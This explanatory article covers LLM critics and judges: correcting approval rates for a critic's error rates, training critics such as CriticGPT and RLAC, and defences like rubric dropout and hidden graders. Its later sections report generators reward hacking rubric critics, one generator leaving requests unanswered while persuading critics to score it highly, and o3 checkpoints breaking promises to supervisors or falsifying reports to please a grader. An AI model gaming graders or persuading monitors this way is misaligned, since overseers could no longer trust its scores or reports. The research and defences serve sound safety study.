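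Once a test has measured a critic's error rates, a team can use them to estimate how much of a generator's work is really acceptable. Let g be that share and p the share that the critic approves. Approved outputs come from two groups. The critic approves acceptable outputs at the true positive rate, which contributes g × TPR. It also approves defective outputs whenever it fails to reject them, which contributes (1 − g) × (1 − TNR). Therefore

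p = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms in g gives

p = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1),

and solving for g gives

g = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Take the earlier example of a critic with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.25 that approved 934 of 1,000 outputs, or 93.4%. Then

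g = (0.934 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.184 / 0.20 = 0.92.

The result is correct but very sensitive to errors in its inputs. Because the formula divides by 0.20, an error of one percentage point in p moves g by five points. An error of the same size in the TPR moves g by about 4.6 points, but one in the TNR moves it by only about 0.4, because few of the outputs are defective.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for the combined uncertainty. If the critic reviews n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ acceptable and m₀ defective outputs to measure its error rates, the variance of the estimate is approximately

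[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

With 1,000 reviewed outputs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the 95% margin of error for this critic is about 21 points either way, so the estimate of 92% would be nearly useless. If the critic's TNR were 0.90 instead of 0.25, the margin would be about 5 points.

People could instead label 200 randomly chosen outputs and count the good ones, which would give a margin of about 4 points without any critic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the two approaches for seven critics that predicted people's preferences between chatbot answers. In all seven cases, direct evaluation with the same number of human labels gave a more precise result. On an easier benchmark, a corrected critic did better than human labels alone. A critic is also more useful if a team can reuse its measured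 error rates for many generators.

The correction can fail in several ways:

- **The critic can't tell good work from bad.** If TPR + TNR is 1, it approves both at the same rate, so p contains no information about g and the formula divides by zero. Close to 1, small errors become enormous.
- **The error rates don't carry over.** Suppose a test with seeded faults gives a TNR of 0.90, but the critic rejects only 70% of real faults. With a TPR of 0.95 and 80% of outputs acceptable, the formula would give 84.7%.
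- **The critic treats generators differently.** Jain and colleagues caution that its error rates may depend on the difficulty of the problem, the type of error and the generator. GPT-5, for example, missed failures in its own programs far more often than in those of unrelated models.
- **The labels are wrong.** Farrag's critics had a false-rejection rate of 10.6% or 3.7% under the same prompt, depending on how carefully the study had checked the programs. Using the wrong rate would bias every corrected score.

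The correction still works when the share of good outputs differs between the test set and real use, as long as the good and bad outputs in the test resemble those in real use. For example, it can use a test set in which half the outputs are defective to estimate the quality of a generator that rarely fails.

The formula can give impossible results. The critic with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.25 will on average approve between 75% and 95% of outputs, depending on their quality. If it approves 96%, the formula gives 105% as the share of outputs that are acceptable. A small excess like this may be chance, but a large or repeated one means the measured error rates no longer apply, and the team should label a new sample.

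## How are critics trained, and what happens when other models train against them?

A critic may learn to approve of the work it reviews if people reward critiques they find pleasant, or to invent problems if they reward long lists of them. Training works better when the critic is rewarded only for faults that a person or a program has confirmed. When a generator then trains against a critic, the critic's scores for its work often keep rising after the work has stopped improving.

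### Learning from human critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models on critiques people had written of short summaries. In one example, a story about a kind king ends by revealing that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

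A single model learned to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, and judge whether a critique was helpful. When asked for a critique, it always produced one, even if the summary was perfect. Its separate yes-or-no judgment of whether the summary had a flaw could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, though some of the extra flaws were trivial. In some summaries, the writer had included a subtle flaw to mislead. People spotted that flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them.

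### Recognising a flaw without stating it

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can point out every flaw it recognises. They had a model write two summaries and chose the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary was flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary and a person judged how serious the stated flaws were.

The model's own estimate picked better summaries than the critiques did, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. The researchers conclude that models may detect problems they don't put into words. They also suggest that, with the summaries, a model might just recognise a careless writer's style without detecting any particular mistake.

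A review gate that counts only faults backed by evidence will lose some of this information. One solution is to still require evidence before failing work, but have a person look at work that the critic rates as probably flawed without identifying a specific fault.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic of code called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they obtained most of the training data:

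1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic always finds it, the contractor tries a harder one.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the edited code, noting whether each one names the inserted bug and whether it invents problems or raises trivial ones.
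4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and the critic trains to score well with the reward model.

Because the contractors know where the bug is, they can tell whether a critique identifies it or only sounds thorough. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were better when they had no known bug to look for.

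The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On code with natural errors, the contractors preferred its critiques 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of those natural errors, which probably made that test easier for people. The reviewers were typical of OpenAI's contractors, so better reviewers might have beaten the model. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews.

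As with OpenAI's later code reviewer, catching more bugs meant making more false claims. CriticGPT invented problems less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. To control this trade, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best data for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

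The critic also found faults outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who read the critique gave a substantially lower rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% when the second person had no critique. The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and some people may have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive.

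### RLAC: one accusation, one check

CriticGPT's reward came from a model of human opinion, so a convincing false complaint could still earn a high score. *RLAC* (2025) has an outside checker test each complaint instead. For short biographies, the training works as follows:

1. The generator writes several biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic names one fact that is probably wrong.
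3. The checker compares that fact with Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is right, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The critic also earns nothing for naming a fact that the biography doesn't contain.
5. Both models train on the results, so that each becomes more likely to produce the kind of output that won.

A critic must name an error to earn a reward, and the checker rejects false accusations, so the critic gains nothing by being agreeable or needlessly harsh.

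The method saves work because a single failure is enough to show that an output is faulty. Let R(c) be 1 if the output meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. The output is fully correct only if

min R(c) = 1, taken over all criteria c.

Finding this minimum directly would mean checking every criterion, so the critic learns to guess which one the work is most likely to fail, and the checker tests only that one.

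RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. Its biographies also contained slightly more correct facts (25.1 on average, compared with 24.3), so RLAC's main advantage is that it needs fewer checks. On programming benchmarks, RLAC raised the average score from 55.1 to 56.6, while a method that ran all the available tests reached 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with about 7.86 million for the other method.

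Two variations show what the method depends on. The table gives averages for eight-sentence biographies by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Checker gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic doesn't learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Full method | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training the generator on random verdicts achieved nothing. Training it against a critic that didn't learn raised the share of correct facts, but partly because the generator stated fewer facts. In the programming experiment, the rate at which an untrained critic's tests exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid what that critic looked for. The rate for the trained critic's tests stayed above 39%.

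The checker doesn't have to be perfect. The code checker relied on model-written solutions that were sometimes wrong, and training still helped. But the checker must be able to test for the kinds of fault that matter. A checker that compares stated facts with Wikipedia can't confirm that a biography leaves out its subject's best-known work, so a critic trained with it would learn not to mention omissions.

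The trained critic also still needs the checker. After 16 rounds, about 60% of the facts it flagged were correct, partly because the generator was making fewer mistakes by then. A developer who used the critic alone would therefore see more false alarms than real errors.

### Training against an incomplete rubric

Most open-ended work has no outside checker, so developers have a critic score each output against a rubric and train the generator to raise that score. OpenAI did this with its rule-based rewards for safety. The generator can then gain points by exploiting the critic's mistakes or the rubric's gaps, which researchers call reward hacking.

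In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the critic. At regular intervals, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the critic had newly marked as met.

With GPT-4o mini as the critic, the share of these new credits that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the generator was mostly learning to get undeserved credit. With GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Both critics made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, implied something it should have stated, or made a related but different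 claim.

A stronger critic did not fix the gaps in the rubric. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, the frontier models picked the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the original model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

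This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A generator that adds a paragraph may gain a point for mentioning a treatment and lose nothing for a false statement that no criterion covers. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims, although Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. Models made both comparisons, and doctors might judge the answers differently.

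### Separating the best outputs

A rubric has to be most accurate for the best outputs, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained model produces an answer y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the original probability, r(y) is the answer's score, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the original. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer that scores 1.0 by about 148 times as much as that of an answer that scores 0.5. The trained model therefore produces mostly top-scoring answers. If the critic wrongly gives some of those answers top scores, the mistakes do far more damage than mistakes about poor answers. The researchers calculated that a critic that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can guide training almost as well as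 a perfect one.

Ordinary rubrics often give two strong answers the same score. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from stronger models, scored them with the current rubric, and had GPT-4.1 compare the top two and write criteria that captured the difference. They repeated the process with the new rubric. For one patient with serious symptoms, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

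The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, and its score on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

| Rubric used in training | Wins, health | Wins, finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
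| Refined on four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the generator learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence that the answers improved. Counting ties as errors, the last refined rubric in the table still gave the better of two strong answers a higher score only 47.9% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the first rubric. With enough training, quality fell even with the refined rubrics, though much later than with the original ones.

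### Outputs that deceive the critic

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether critics are harder to fool when they reason before giving a score. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the standard of quality and trained smaller critics to reproduce them, some with a reasoning step and some without. They then trained generators against those critics.

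Every generator trained against a non-reasoning critic ended up scoring high with that critic and low with GPT-OSS-120B. Larger critics delayed this but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent it either, though they raised the critic's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B slightly, from 0.878 to 0.897.

Generators trained against reasoning critics got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B too. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that one generator, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to leave requests unanswered and write text that persuaded critics to give it a high score anyway. All 100 outputs they inspected did this. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public benchmark of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the generator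 above Gemini 2.5. The researchers rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to warn it about the tactic, but it still did not detect it.

A critic's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when a generator trains against it. The reasoning critic behind this result agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly less often than the largest non-reasoning critic did, yet training against the two critics produced very different generators.

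### Learning what the grader wants

A generator might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a particular trick. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

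The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers made the grader's and leadership's preferences conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that its developers wanted the same thing.

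In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

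The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The researchers repeated the experiment with harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and the law, but their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in some tests but weak or uncertain in others. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, since these versions had no safety training.

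If a generator tends to produce whatever it predicts a critic will reward, fixing one loophole in the critic won't remove that tendency, because the generator will adapt to the corrected critic in the same way. Good scores from the critic are then weak evidence of how the generator behaves when it predicts that its output won't be graded.

### Defences

**Revising the criteria.** A rubric written before training can't cover every habit the generator will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of responses during training and adds criteria for errors or strengths the rubric missed. The method improved results on three benchmarks by up to eight percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

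Varying which criteria count takes fewer resources. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no single trick earned points every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in training, graded the results. Late in training on science questions, the largest generator averaged 57.4% with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% without dropout. The gain on medical questions was only two points, and one of the smaller models didn't benefit from dropping half.

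Repeated criteria weaken this defence. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further.

**Hidden checks.** The same experiment shows the value of a grader that the generator never trains against. Without dropout, the science score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as that grader, peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and then fell by more than 21 points, while the training critic's score kept rising. Consistently harsher grading alone wouldn't explain this divergence. A team that kept the model from step 200 would have done better than one that used dropout and trained to the end.

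Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second critic. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the frontier models' scores peaked. But it measures only how well the generator has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

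A hidden grader can also share the training critic's weaknesses, as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Researchers can test a detection method in advance by planting a known bias in the training critic and checking whether the method detects the generator exploiting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for this.

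**Human labels.** Zhang and colleagues describe regularly collecting new human judgments as the standard remedy for reward hacking, but a slow and expensive one. None of these experiments measured how many judgments a team needs. Reading a modest sample can expose a common trick. If a trick appears in 3% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The reader still has to recognise it, and people missed most of the misleading flaws in OpenAI's summaries even with a critic's help. A subtle trick may therefore need several readers, or one who knows the subject well.
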